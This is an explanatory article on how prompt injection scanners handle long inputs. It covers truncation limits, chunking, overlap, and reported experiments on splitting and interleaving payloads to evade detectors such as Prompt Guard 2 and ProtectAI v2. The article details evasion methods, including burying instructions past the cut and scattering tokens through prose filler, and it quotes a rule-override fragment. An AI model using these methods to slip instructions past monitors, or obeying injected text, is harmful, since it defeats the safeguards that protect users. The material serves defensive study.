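# Split payloads, truncation and chunk boundaries in prompt injection scanning

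## What does an injection scanner read, and what does the model read?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which a piece of text makes the model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the task its user or developer set. The attack is possible because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any fetched material as one continuous text, and a sentence's position in that text doesn't show whether the model should obey it or only read it.

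Many applications use a scanner, also called a detector or guard model, to score text for signs of injection before the main model acts on it. The scanner is a separate classifier, and it usually reads much less text at a time than the model it protects. An attacker can exploit this difference by putting an instruction beyond the part that the scanner reads, or by splitting the instruction so that no scanned piece looks like an attack.

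### Direct and indirect injection

Suppose a company has an assistant that can read files and publish posts on the company blog. An employee who types a message telling the assistant to drop its rules and publish something forbidden is attempting a direct injection. In an indirect injection, the employee innocently asks for a summary of a document in which someone else has planted an instruction, which the employee may never see. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the documentation of a commercial scanner, gives the example of a document containing an instruction to announce on the company blog that the company has suffered a security breach.

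Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents, which are language models that call tools such as email search or a web browser and act on the results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) lists places where an outsider can write text that an agent will later read, including calendar descriptions, email bodies, table cells and reviews on a booking site. Some of these are short, but a web page or a supplier's report can run to many thousands of words, which can exceed the scanner's reading limit. Direct injection can also exceed it, since a user can paste in a very long prompt.

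### From the document to the main model

Suppose a scanner that reads 512 tokens at a time is checking a 10,000-token report with the blog instruction somewhere inside it. A token is the unit of text a model processes, often a word or part of a word. Google Cloud estimates that a token is about four characters, so the report is about 40,000 characters long.

The assistant fetches the report, and a tokenizer turns the text into tokens. The software then has to fit those tokens into the scanner's context window, the largest number of tokens it can read in one pass. It can truncate the report, keeping the first 512 tokens and discarding the rest, or it can divide the report into pieces and scan each one. The scanner returns a score for the text it received. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation of a small openly available scanner, describes the output as one of two labels, "benign"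 or "malicious", and the label is based on a probability. Mozilla.ai's software library, whose documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* is named after the same scanner, uses the probability of the malicious class as the risk score and passes the text if the benign class has the higher probability.

If the report passes, the main model receives all 10,000 tokens. The truncating and dividing happened only on the scanner's copy.

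The application treats a text as an attack when its score reaches a set threshold. With two classes, picking the more likely one is the same as using a threshold of 0.5, but an operator can change it. Lowering the threshold reduces the share of attacks that the scanner misses (the false-negative rate) but increases the share of harmless inputs that it flags (the false-positive rate). Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes Google's hosted scanning service, which offers this choice as three confidence levels. The overview recommends starting with one of the two less sensitive levels for injection detection, and using the most sensitive only where missing an attack would be worse than wrongly blocking a good deal of text.

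A false alarm can delay an agent's task or make it fail. In the setup Liu studied, the scanner checks every tool output before it enters the agent's context, and a flagged output is either dropped or sent to a human while the task waits. One scanner gave its highest score to a bare confirmation that a password had been updated. An application that acted on that score would have abandoned a harmless task. Harmless outputs also far outnumber attacks in normal use, so Liu compares scanners at the threshold where each flags only 1% of harmless inputs. Operators who want few false alarms need a fairly high threshold, which means the scanner flags an output only when the text it reads contains strong evidence of an attack.

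### Why scanners are small

The main model cannot safely start until the scanner has finished. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents. It checks each request before the agent sees it and each answer before the customer sees it. Both checks can block a message, so neither can run in the background, and their delay adds to the customer's wait.

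That delay depends heavily on the scanner's size. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) presents a classifier with 184 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. On one graphics card, it took 11.6 milliseconds per prompt, while Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters, took 387.4. Larger scanners also need more memory. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) measured 0.7 gigabytes and 18 milliseconds per sample for the ProtectAI v2 scanner, and 16 gigabytes and 141 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2. Using a general-purpose language model as the judge is slower still. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports between 1.5 and 5.9 seconds per prompt, with about 4 seconds for the most accurate single judge.

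A delay of a few seconds may be tolerable once, but a single request to an agent can set off many checks in sequence, as *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) points out. Scanning twenty tool outputs would take an agent under half a second in total at ProtectAI v2's speed, but 80 seconds at 4 seconds a check.

These pressures also keep the context window short. Most of these scanners are built on the standard transformer, whose attention step compares every token with every other, so doubling the input length quadruples the computation in that step. Training sets a limit too. *Semalith v1.4* was trained on inputs of at most 256 tokens and kept the same cap in use, with its tokenizer discarding anything beyond it.

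Liu's appendix gives the settings for fifteen scanners, each run as its published model card documents. Ten have a window of 512 tokens, one reads 1,024 and four read 2,048. A selection:

| Scanner | Context window (tokens) | Handling of longer input |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 512 | Truncate |
| PIGuard | 512 | Truncate |
| Prismor-1.5B | 512 | Truncate |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M and 86M) | 512 | Split into 512-token segments |
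| Sheltron | 1,024 | Split into overlapping windows |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 2,048 | Truncate |
| Wolf Defender | 2,048 | Truncate |
| Horizon-Labs | 2,048 | Truncate |

Eleven of the fifteen truncate, all except Sheltron and Meta's three Prompt Guard models. Meta advises developers to split longer prompts and scan the segments in parallel, so that the scanner can detect a violation anywhere in the prompt. The advice carries some weight because Meta itself uses Prompt Guard 2 in production, as part of the security framework described in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025).

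A scanner's stated window can overstate how much untrusted text fits in it. Prismor wraps its input in a chat template, and its model card truncates the whole wrapped prompt at 512 tokens. On a long input, this cuts off the marker that opens the model's reply, so Liu shortened only the text and kept the template whole. A larger model does not necessarily read more of the text. Liu also tried two general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters as judges, and truncated each tool output they received to 6,000 characters. By Google's rule of thumb, that is about 1,500 tokens, or 15% of the example report.

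Main models have much larger context windows than scanners. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of 1 million tokens for every current model, including the cheapest, and OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for the company's latest. These windows are about 2,000 times the size of a 512-token scanner's and about 500 times the size of a 2,048-token scanner's.

Short windows are common, but some scanners have longer ones. Google's hosted service now screens up to 65,536 tokens for injection, while an earlier version of the Google Cloud documentation listed a limit of 2,000. The new limit has room for six copies of the example report, but a main model with a million-token window can read about fifteen times as much as the scanner.

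### Scanning in chunks

A chunk, also called a segment or window, is a piece of a longer input that the scanner scores on its own. The stride is the distance between the starts of neighbouring chunks, and the overlap is the chunk length minus the stride. Sheltron's 1,024-token windows start 768 tokens apart, so each shares 256 tokens with the next. When the stride equals the chunk length, the chunks don't overlap.

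For a document of *n* tokens, a chunk length of *w* and a stride of *s*, the number of chunks is 1 + (*n* − *w*)/*s*, with the fraction rounded up. The 10,000-token report therefore makes 20 chunks of 512 tokens laid end to end, the last of them only partly full. With an overlap of 128 tokens it makes 26, and with an overlap of 256 it makes 39. (The count leaves aside the few special tokens that a scanner adds to each chunk.)

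The scanner now returns 20 scores, but the application needs one decision. The usual method is the max rule, which flags the document if its highest-scoring chunk exceeds the threshold. Liu scored Sheltron and the Prompt Guard models this way. Averaging the scores would be easy to defeat. If one chunk of the report scored 0.99 and the other nineteen scored 0.01, the average would be about 0.06 and the report would not be flagged. Under the max rule, the report scores 0.99, and harmless text in other chunks can't lower that score.

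### Three ways to miss an instruction

Suppose the scanner truncates and the blog instruction begins at token 6,000. The scanner reads the first 512 tokens, about 5% of the report, and the other 9,488 go to the main model unexamined. The instruction therefore has no effect on the score. A better classifier with the same window would also miss it, because the failure comes from the scanner's coverage rather than its ability to recognise an attack.

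Chunking covers the whole report but can split an instruction across two chunks. Suppose the instruction is 40 tokens long and begins at token 500. If the chunks don't overlap, the first contains the instruction's first 13 tokens and the second contains the remaining 27. Each fragment sits among several hundred tokens of ordinary business prose, and the scanner may find neither suspicious enough to flag. This can happen even if the attacker knows nothing about the chunks. Overlapping the chunks is an obvious remedy. If the second chunk starts at token 385 instead of 513, it contains the entire instruction.

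Overlap cannot help when the parts of an instruction are far apart. In a technique called payload splitting, an attacker might place one part near token 1,000, another near 4,500 and a third near 8,000, with harmless text, called filler, between them. The scanner reads every token, and each part may fit whole within a window, but no 512-token window can hold two parts at once, whatever the stride. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) describes long prompts built on this principle that passed several well-known scanners.

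The pieces of a payload can arrive in different files, outputs from different tools or successive turns of a conversation, and the main model may still have all of them in its context at once. A long scanning window doesn't protect against this if the application scans each piece separately. Google's service has a 65,536-token window, but it inspects each prompt and each response separately and keeps no conversation history.

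Splitting a payload makes an attack harder to complete, because the main model has to put the pieces back together. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it passes the scanner and the main model then reconstructs the instruction and carries it out. Smaller pieces are more likely to pass the scanner, but the main model may fail to connect them. The share of attempts in which the main model does what the attacker wanted (the attack success rate) can therefore be well below the share that the scanner misses (the false-negative rate).

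### The assumption behind chunked scanning

As Zhou and colleagues state, scanning by chunks with the max rule assumes that a malicious input contains at least one chunk that looks malicious by itself. For the input to be flagged, at least one chunk must score above the threshold at the chosen chunk length and stride.

Scoring a text in chunks is reasonable for ordinary injections, because a planted instruction is often a sentence or two of explicit commands and fits easily into 512 tokens. The method comes from long-document classification, where researchers with short-window models split a text, scored the parts and pooled the results. The writer of such a document usually has no interest in how the software divides it, but an attacker does, and can arrange the text so that the evidence in every chunk stays weak. This is easier when the operator sets a high threshold to avoid false alarms,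 since each chunk can then contain more evidence without being flagged.

The max rule also cannot recover information lost when the text is split, because it receives only one score per chunk and none of the words. If a harmless report and a report with a scattered instruction both produce twenty low scores, the application passes both.

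## What happens to text beyond the scanner's token limit?

Most of the scanners in Liu's test truncate their input, so they would return one score for the 10,000-token report instead of twenty, based only on the text left after truncation.

### How a library drops text silently

Developers rarely write the truncation step themselves. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which documents the ProtectAI v2 scanner, includes sample code that turns truncation on and sets the maximum length to 512 tokens. HikmaAI publishes sample code with the same two settings for its own detector. A developer who copies either sample will truncate long documents at 512 tokens, perhaps without noticing.

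With those settings, the application passes the whole report to the library, and the tokenizer truncates it to 512 tokens, including a special marker at each end. The library then returns a label and a probability for the remaining text. It raises no error, because the developer asked for truncation, and the result doesn't include the number of discarded tokens.

Suppose the report opens with an ordinary executive summary, and the classifier gives it a 0.99 probability of being safe. Every other document with the same opening will also get 0.99, whatever follows. The score is based only on the executive summary, but the application applies it to all 10,000 tokens. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that flags the report with the hidden instruction would also flag a harmless report with the same opening.

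An application can record how much text the scanner missed by counting the tokens before truncation and logging that count beside the score. The count should come from the scanner's own tokenizer. A character limit is only a rough substitute, since four characters per token is an average for English, and text full of codes or unusual symbols can produce many more tokens per character.

### Keeping the start, the end or both

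Truncation usually keeps the start of a text, but software can keep the end instead, or take half its allowance from each. For the 10,000-token report, ignoring the special markers, the options work out as follows:

| Part kept | Tokens the scanner reads | Tokens it never reads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–512 | 513–10,000 |
| End | 9,489–10,000 | 1–9,488 |
| Both | 1–256 and 9,745–10,000 | 257–9,744 |

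The software that runs the scanner can determine which part of the text is kept. *Does vLLM support token truncation?*, a forum answer about a library for running language models, explains that the library's truncation option for text generation keeps only the last tokens of a prompt. If a language model serves as a judge, this truncation would remove its instructions first, because they usually come at the start of its prompt.

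All three options leave 9,488 tokens unread. If a 40-token instruction landed at a random position, a scanner that keeps one end of the text would receive the whole instruction about 4.7% of the time. Keeping both ends lowers this to 4.4%, because the instruction can then be cut off at two edges instead of one.

Attackers don't choose positions at random, and some can write only in certain places. A visitor who comments on a web page usually adds text near the bottom, so keeping the end when truncating would help against them. Keeping the start would help against someone who controls a document's title. Keeping both ends covers both cases, but it does little against an attacker who controls the whole document and can put the instruction in the middle without having to disguise it.

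### An early report about Protect AI's detector

Users noticed the problem early. In *Long text is systematically not detected*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gabrieleai reported that Protect AI's DeBERTa-based detector would not flag an injection pasted after almost any Wikipedia article. The example was a description of Wikimedia Commons followed by a one-line instruction.

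A maintainer replied that one reason was the limited context length of BERT models, the family of small language models that includes DeBERTa. The team planned to experiment with longer windows, but the maintainer thought it better to address the problem when the detector runs, with different truncation techniques. The maintainer linked to the code that does this in LLM Guard, Protect AI's open-source scanning toolkit.

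The token limit explains a miss on a full-length article, but probably not on the posted example, which is about 300 words long. That is under 2,000 characters, or fewer than 500 tokens by Google's rule of thumb, so the detector probably processed the instruction and still scored the text as harmless. The more likely cause is dilution, which a longer window would not have fixed. Dilution is the weakening of a scanner's response as malicious text becomes a smaller share of its input.

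LLM Guard's match type setting controls how the toolkit presents a prompt to the classifier. A changelog entry reproduced by Safety CLI lists the addition of sentence matching, which is more accurate but slower, and Protect AI's own changelog mentions further match types for the injection scanner. The usage example in Protect AI's documentation page, *Prompt Injection Scanner*, selects the "full" type, and a note below it suggests that switching might improve accuracy on longer prompts. If "full" passes the prompt in one piece, the name is misleading, because a classifier running with the model card's settings still reads only 512 tokens of it. A developer who copies the example would then have to change the match type to get wider coverage.

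Little of this is likely to change. The v2 model card's sample code still truncates at 512 tokens. Ben reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that the LLM Guard repository became read-only on July 9, 2026, after Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI. The post appeared on the blog of Grepture, which sells a competing product. Developers can still install the toolkit, but it is unlikely to get fixes.

### Limits in commercial services

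With a hosted scanner, the operator usually can't inspect the tokenizer or the truncation step and has to rely on the provider's documentation. Microsoft and Google Cloud each state a maximum length for injection checks. Amazon Web Services (AWS) limits the rate instead, according to its *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas*.

| Service | Documented limit | Documented result for longer input |
|---|---|---|
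| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters for the user prompt and 10,000 for documents, per call | Error |
| Google Model Armor | 65,536 tokens | "Match found" if the filter detects an attack, otherwise "execution skipped" |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | A rate in text units per second, with no maximum length per request | None stated |

Microsoft's limit is about 2,500 tokens, a quarter of the example report. An error is safer than silent truncation because the application learns that the check didn't happen, but the error can still be ambiguous. In API Management, a gateway many Azure customers use for their traffic, Microsoft returns error code 403 both when a request is too long and when the service detects malicious content, so an application that looks only at the code can't tell a long document from an attack. The API Management documentation page also describes text windows with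 an optional overlap, and operators can change the window size only for responses. The page doesn't explain how the windows fit with the error for long input, so it's worth testing with a long harmless request. The check for prompt attacks is also off by default.

Google's service now reports more clearly when it could not fully check a text. When the limit was 2,000 tokens, Google Cloud's documentation warned that longer input would reduce accuracy, "but no error is returned". Another superseded version raised the limit to 10,000 tokens and introduced the "skipped" status. Google Cloud now also attaches a message that detection was skipped because the text exceeded the token limit.

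That status protects the main model only if the application acts on it. Code that blocks only on "match found" will pass an over-long text, just as if the service had truncated it silently. Google's service also skips files larger than 4 megabytes. Its real-time streaming mode has no token limit, while its buffered streaming mode keeps the 65,536-token limit.

AWS's quota for Bedrock's content filters ranges from 25 to 200 text units per second, depending on the region. A text unit is 1,000 characters, according to Wring, so the example report comes to 40 units, more than the lowest regional quotas allow in one second. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*, the reference page for the scanning call, lists errors for exceeded quotas and invalid input, but doesn't specify which of them, if any, a single 40-unit request would cause. The documentation for a newer AWS call has a similar gap, as AWS's *Quotas*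 lists only a maximum of 1,500 requests per minute.

Unlike a truncating classifier's output, the AWS response includes two character counts, which AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* defines as the characters "guarded" and the total. An application can hold back any text whose guarded count is lower than its total.

### Passing, rejecting or splitting long text

Letting text beyond the limit through unscanned keeps the application fully useful but gives up all protection against that text. Silent truncation has the same effect. This may be tolerable for a summariser with no tools, where the worst result is a misleading summary, but it's a poor choice for an agent that can send email or publish posts.

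Rejecting text that exceeds the limit keeps unscanned text from reaching the model, but how much legitimate text it blocks depends on the limit. A 512-token window holds roughly 2,000 characters, about a page, so an application that rejected everything longer would block most reports and web pages. With Google's limit, rejections would be rare. LLM Guard already includes a scanner that enforces a maximum token count, according to AppSec Santa's review. Rejection also lets outsiders interrupt an agent's work, because someone who writes a very long review or pads a shared document can make a task fail without including any malicious instruction.

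Splitting the text lets the scanner read all of it. When Lakera, another scanner provider, introduced a limit of 8,191 tokens, it told customers to split longer inputs into chunks and send them in parallel requests (Lakera, 2023). Gateways can split the text for the customer. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, warns that prompts over Microsoft's 10,000-character limit fail without chunking. AISIX, a competing gateway, never truncates longer text but splits it and checks every chunk in a separate call, according to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, a page of its documentation.

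The service fees for splitting can be small. Azure bills one unit per 1,000 characters, rounded up for each request, according to LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, so four calls of 10,000 characters use 40 units. At the 38 cents per 1,000 units in LiteLLM's sample configuration, checking the example report costs about 1.5 cents. Splitting also gives the scanner more chances to raise a false alarm, and a boundary can cut through an instruction unless the chunks overlap.

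Splitting text also requires deciding what to do when a scanner call fails. If three chunks pass and the fourth call times out, a quarter of the report is still unexamined. AISIX then blocks the request by default. Its time limit applies to each call, not to the whole check. With the three-second limit in its sample settings, four consecutive calls could take up to twelve seconds.

### Forwarding only scanned text

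An application can instead truncate the document before the scan and give the same shortened text to the scanner and the main model. In the running example, both would receive only the first 512 tokens, so the blog instruction at token 6,000 would never reach the assistant.

This closes the gap without extra scans, but it can make the assistant much less useful. The employee who asked for a summary of the report would get a summary of its first page, and the assistant might present it as a summary of the whole. The application should tell both the employee and the assistant that the text is incomplete. It can also reduce the loss by selecting text relevant to the request. If the employee asks about delivery dates, the application can search the report for passages about delivery, keep as many as fit in the scanner's window, and scan and forward only those. This works better for specific questions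 than for summaries.

This protection lasts only while the main model has no other way to get the discarded text. If the agent can open the original file with a tool, the 9,488 unscanned tokens can enter its context later. The application therefore has to treat that tool output as new input and apply the same rule to it.

If an application forwards only scanned text, every token the main model reads has been in at least one scan. But catching a split payload usually requires all the necessary pieces to appear in the same scan. Suppose an agent fetches three supplier emails of 400 tokens each. Each email fits in the scanner's 512-token window, so the scanner reads each one in full, in a separate scan, and the application forwards exactly what was scanned. If an instruction is split among the three emails, the main model receives all of it within 1,200 tokens of email, but no scan contained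 more than one piece.

The same problem arises when an application splits the long report into 20 chunks and forwards them all after each one passes the scan. Truncation alone would prevent this only if all the untrusted text in the main model's context fit into one scanner window. Few agents could do useful work with only 512 tokens of untrusted text.

### How truncation distorts detection scores

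Truncation also affects the scores by which operators choose a scanner. Some injected texts in a benchmark may lie entirely beyond the cut. The scanner then sees only harmless text, and it flags the sample only by a false alarm. Let *p* be the share of attack samples with the injection beyond the cut, *d* the detection rate when the scanner can see the injection, and *f* the false-positive rate on the harmless text that remains. The measured detection rate is then:

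(1 − *p*) × *d* + *p* × *f*

A scanner that detects 90% of the injections within its token limit, with a false-positive rate of 1%, scores 90% on a benchmark of short texts, where *p* is zero. If 30% of the injections lie beyond the cut, the score falls to about 63%, and if 80% do, it falls to about 19%. The classifier is equally good at recognising attacks in all three cases, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it is weak. A high score on short texts can also lead an operator to expect too much of a scanner that will receive long documents.

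The formula also limits how much truncation could have affected Liu's results. Liu tested the scanners on BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attacks at the start, middle or end of emails, tables and code answers. PIGuard, which truncates at 512 tokens, caught 95.1% of the injections at a 1% false-positive rate. At most about 5% of the injections can therefore have been beyond that limit, assuming the 1% rate also holds for the truncated samples. ProtectAI v2 is built on the same DeBERTa model and has the same window, but it caught only 0.7%. Nearly all of its misses must therefore be attacks that were within the window but that the classifier failed to recognise.

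The effect of window length is less clear on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. The two best detectors, Horizon-Labs (82.2%) and Wolf Defender (73.8%), both read 2,048 tokens, but Prismor caught 72.2% of injections with a 512-token window, and Sentinel v2 caught only 20.8% with 2,048. Liu attributes the differences mainly to whether a detector's training inputs resembled the benchmark's, and doesn't report separate detection rates for injections inside and outside each window. Those rates would let an operator tell how much the token limit affects a scanner's score.

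Truncation can also make the false-positive rate misleadingly low, because the scanner examines only the opening of a long harmless document and so has fewer chances to raise a false alarm. An operator who sets a threshold with a truncating scanner and then switches to scanning every chunk should measure the false-positive rate again.

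## Do overlapping chunks catch an instruction that has been cut up?

Scanning every chunk instead of truncating covers the whole document, but a boundary between two chunks can cut an instruction in half. Overlapping the chunks prevents this if the instruction is unbroken and not too long. Zhou and colleagues tested four scanners and found that overlap does much less against an attacker who has scattered the instruction's words through a long text.

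### The longest instruction that always fits

Let *W* be the chunk length and *S* the stride, both in tokens. The chunks begin at token 1, token *S* + 1, token 2*S* + 1 and so on. Now take an instruction anywhere in the document and find the last chunk that begins at or before the instruction's first token. The instruction begins at most *S* − 1 tokens into that chunk, because the next chunk begins *S* tokens in. From that point, at least *W* − (*S* − 1) tokens of the chunk remain. An unbroken instruction therefore always lies whole inside some chunk if its length is at most:

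*W* − *S* + 1

An instruction is guaranteed to fit whole in at least one chunk if it is at most one token longer than the overlap. An instruction two tokens longer than the overlap may not fit. If it begins on the last token before a new chunk, the old chunk cuts off its last token and the new chunk misses its first.

With 512-token chunks and a stride of 256, the limit is 257 tokens, or about 1,000 characters of English. Without overlap, the stride is 512 and the limit falls to a single token. Overlap nearly doubles the number of scans for the 10,000-token report, from 20 to 39.

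Many injections are much shorter than 257 tokens. In one scanner's training data, Liu found 111 prompts that each paired an attack from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections against agents, with a generic task sentence. Their median length was 178 characters, or about 45 tokens. A stride of 413 would cover any instruction of up to 100 tokens and would need only 24 scans of the report. Longer instructions need a shorter stride, so the number of scans rises quickly. Covering instructions of up to 400 tokens takes 85 scans, and covering every instruction that fits in the window takes a stride of one token and 9,489 scans.

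A scanner can miss an instruction that lies whole inside a chunk, because the surrounding text dilutes it, and it can also catch an instruction that has been cut. Without overlap, a chunk boundary cuts a randomly placed 40-token instruction about 7.6% of the time. One of the two chunks then contains at least 20 consecutive tokens of the instruction, which may well be enough for a scanner to flag a blunt command.

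### Overlap in current products

F5 sells a gateway for traffic between applications and language models, and its scanners overlap their chunks by half by default. F5's *Prompt Guard* documents an experimental scanner, built on Meta's model, that uses 512-token chunks. F5 says the overlap will capture an injection at the edge of a chunk, but this is certain only for injections of up to 257 tokens. F5's *Prompt Injection* describes the company's regular scanner, whose default chunks are only 128 tokens long, which lowers the limit to 65 tokens, or about 260 characters. A planted paragraph could easily be longer, although an operator can raise the chunk length to 512.

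Sheltron has the same 257-token limit as F5's experimental scanner but needs only a third as many scans, each covering twice as much text. *SusFactor*, a page in the documentation of Mozilla.ai's library, describes a classifier made by 0DIN that uses chunks of 510 tokens and a stride of 460. Two special tokens take up the rest of its 512-token window. 0DIN also offers the classifier as a hosted service but doesn't publish the service's chunk length or stride, so customers can't calculate its limit, and the two versions can disagree on very long inputs.

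Meta's advice to split long prompts into segments doesn't mention overlap. Neither does DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, the reference page for a software library that runs Meta's scanner on texts of any length. A developer who follows either may produce chunks that don't overlap. DragonHPC's library, Sheltron and SusFactor all use the max rule.

| Scanner | Chunk length | Stride | Longest instruction certain to fit | Scans of the 10,000-token report |
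|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5, experimental | 512 | 256 | 257 | 39 |
| F5, regular | 128 | 64 | 65 | 156 |
| Sheltron | 1,024 | 768 | 257 | 13 |
| *SusFactor*, run locally | 510 | 460 | 51 | 22 |
| Prompt Guard 2, split without overlap | 512 | 512 | 1 | 20 |

### Pieces too far apart to share a chunk

Overlap adds chunks but doesn't make them longer. If two pieces of an instruction are at least *W* tokens apart, no chunk of *W* tokens can contain both, whatever the stride.

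Pieces that are closer together may share a chunk, depending on where they fall. Let *L* be the number of tokens from the start of the first piece to the end of the last, filler included. With 512-token chunks and a stride of 256, one chunk always holds all the pieces if *L* is at most 257, and no chunk does if *L* is more than 512. For lengths in between, the share of positions at which all the pieces fit into one chunk is:

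(*W* − *L* + 1) / *S*

For pieces that span 400 tokens, this is 44%, compared with 22% without overlap. An attacker who can write enough text can reduce it to zero by adding filler.

### The Prompt Overflow experiments

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues measured how often scattered instructions get past a scanner that reads every chunk. They tested ProtectAI v2, both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian HAP-125M, an IBM classifier that looks for toxic language rather than injection. They started with 5,000 malicious prompts for each injection scanner and 10,000 for IBM's classifier, then kept only the prompts that each scanner flagged when it read them alone and in one piece. This left 1,311 prompts for ProtectAI v2, 1,266 for Prompt Guard 2 86M, 890 for the 22M version and 1,510 for IBM's classifier.

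Each scanner could therefore recognise all of its test prompts when they were intact, so any later miss must come from the rearrangement. However, the results are not overall miss rates, because the filter removed about three quarters or more of the prompts. Each scanner was also tested on its own set of prompts, so a difference between two scanners may partly reflect the sets.

Zhou and colleagues kept the wording of each prompt and spread it over blocks about as long as the scanner's window, filling the rest of each block with harmless text. Each block held at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 tokens of the original prompt. In one layout these tokens sat together at the end of the block, and in another they were interleaved with the filler. The scanner then processed the result in 512-token chunks, either without overlap or with a stride of 256, and the researchers applied the max rule with a threshold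 of 0.5.

For Prompt Guard 2 86M, with a repeated placeholder word as filler, these shares of the prompts evaded the scanner:

| Original tokens per chunk | Together, no overlap | Together, with overlap | Interleaved, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.5% | 49.5% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 27.3% | 99.9% |

Overlap reduced evasion by 11 percentage points at four tokens per chunk when the tokens were grouped together. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overlap recovering evidence that a boundary had split, but their layout makes that doubtful. If the blocks line up with the chunks, as intended, no boundary splits a group of tokens, and the next group is 512 tokens away. An overlapping chunk would then contain the same few tokens, but nearer its middle.

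The position of a fragment within its chunk could explain the gain. With four tokens per chunk, one short prompt scored 0.86 when the tokens came at the start of each chunk and 0.02 when they came at the end. The extra chunks may have helped because they contain the same fragment at a different position. Under the max rule, they can never lower a document's score, because the chunks at a stride of 256 include all the chunks at a stride of 512. Harmless documents also get more chances to score high, so overlap can add false alarms.

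Interleaving tokens hid prompts from Prompt Guard 2 86M more effectively than putting less of the prompt in each chunk. With sixteen interleaved tokens per chunk, 99.9% of the prompts evaded the scanner, compared with 49.5% with four consecutive tokens per chunk. The scanner seems to respond to short phrases, which interleaving breaks up.

An accidental finding in the same study supports this. The researchers cut up a prompt labelled harmless, in which a user asks for help with a novel. One chunk that consisted of filler and the words "your previous rules and" scored 0.999. The full prompt does ask the model to forget its rules for a while, so the label is debatable. This sensitivity also suggests that an accidental cut is less dangerous than a deliberate one. Without overlap, the scanner still caught about 40% of the prompts from fragments of at most four tokens, and a boundary that cuts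 an ordinary instruction in two leaves a much longer fragment.

Lowering the threshold would not have caught many of the published examples. With four tokens at the start of each chunk, three of the example prompts scored below 0.06. With eight tokens, they scored 0.72 or more. The score jumped once a chunk contained enough of a telling phrase, and before that it gave little warning. Some operators also choose a much higher threshold than 0.5. F5's sample configurations use 0.95, at which evasion could only be equal or higher. (Zhou and colleagues propose adding up weak scores from neighbouring chunks instead of relying on the highest one.)

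It's harder to say how much of the interleaving result is due to chunking. Interleaving puts words in different chunks, but it also puts filler between words in the same chunk. A scanner with a window long enough for the entire text wouldn't split it, but might still fail to connect words that are dozens of tokens apart. Zhou and colleagues don't report a test that spreads a short prompt's words within a single chunk, which would have shown how much the spacing matters by itself.

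The other scanners gave quite different results. The evasion rates below are for chunks of four original tokens. Prompt Guard 2 86M's rate of 50% is the same as its rate with overlap.

| Scanner | Placeholder filler, together | Placeholder filler, interleaved | Prose from a novel, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 9% | 82% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 50% | 100% | 100% |
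| Granite Guardian HAP-125M | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The smaller Prompt Guard model handled placeholder filler better than the larger one, though the two were tested on different sets of prompts. Evasion of the smaller model dropped towards zero as the number of tokens increased when they were placed together, but stayed at around 82% when they were interleaved.

Evasion of the IBM classifier stayed near 99% or 100% at every density, in both layouts, with and without overlap, so the result is little help in telling which condition matters. Zhou and colleagues treat it as evidence that the weakness is structural and affects any scanner that scores chunks separately. But several hundred tokens of filler might have hidden even an intact toxic sentence from this classifier, and the study doesn't report a test of that.

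### Prose as filler

Evasion of ProtectAI v2 depended on the type of filler. With a repeated placeholder word, no prompt evaded the scanner at any of the four densities. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the placeholder with passages from *Pride and Prejudice*, leaving the prompts and their layout unchanged, the evasion rate rose to 92.3% at four tokens per chunk and about 37% at sixteen.

They conclude that the scanner treats fluent prose as a sign that a text is harmless. Another explanation is that ProtectAI v2 tends to flag text that doesn't look like prose. Liu found that it flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 9.8% of software projects' README files. It also flagged 30.1% and 66.9% of the tool outputs from two agent benchmarks, though none contained planted instructions. These outputs were records and confirmations, so their unusual format probably set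 off the scanner.

A few stray words in a long run of placeholders also look nothing like prose. Zhou and colleagues checked that the filler alone scored below 0.01, but for ProtectAI v2 they don't report scores for harmless prompts cut up in the same way. If those also scored close to 1, the scanner would have reached its 0% evasion rate by flagging any prompt cut up this way, without recognising the attacks.

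Under either explanation, the result with prose is the better guide to what would happen in a real document. An attacker who hides an instruction in a supplier's report can use the report's paragraphs as filler and has no reason to use placeholders. Zhou and colleagues also ran ProtectAI v2 on every chunk, so operators who let it truncate its input get even less protection.

Smaller changes to the filler mattered too. Swapping one placeholder word for another raised Prompt Guard 2 22M's score for one example prompt from 0.05 to 0.66 and for another from 0.09 to 0.86, but lowered it for a third from 0.78 to 0.55. An operator who tests a scanner with artificial padding may therefore get a result that doesn't hold for real documents. A safer test embeds the attacks in the kinds of text the application handles, and includes some harmless instructions cut up in the same way for comparison.

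### From evasion to a working attack

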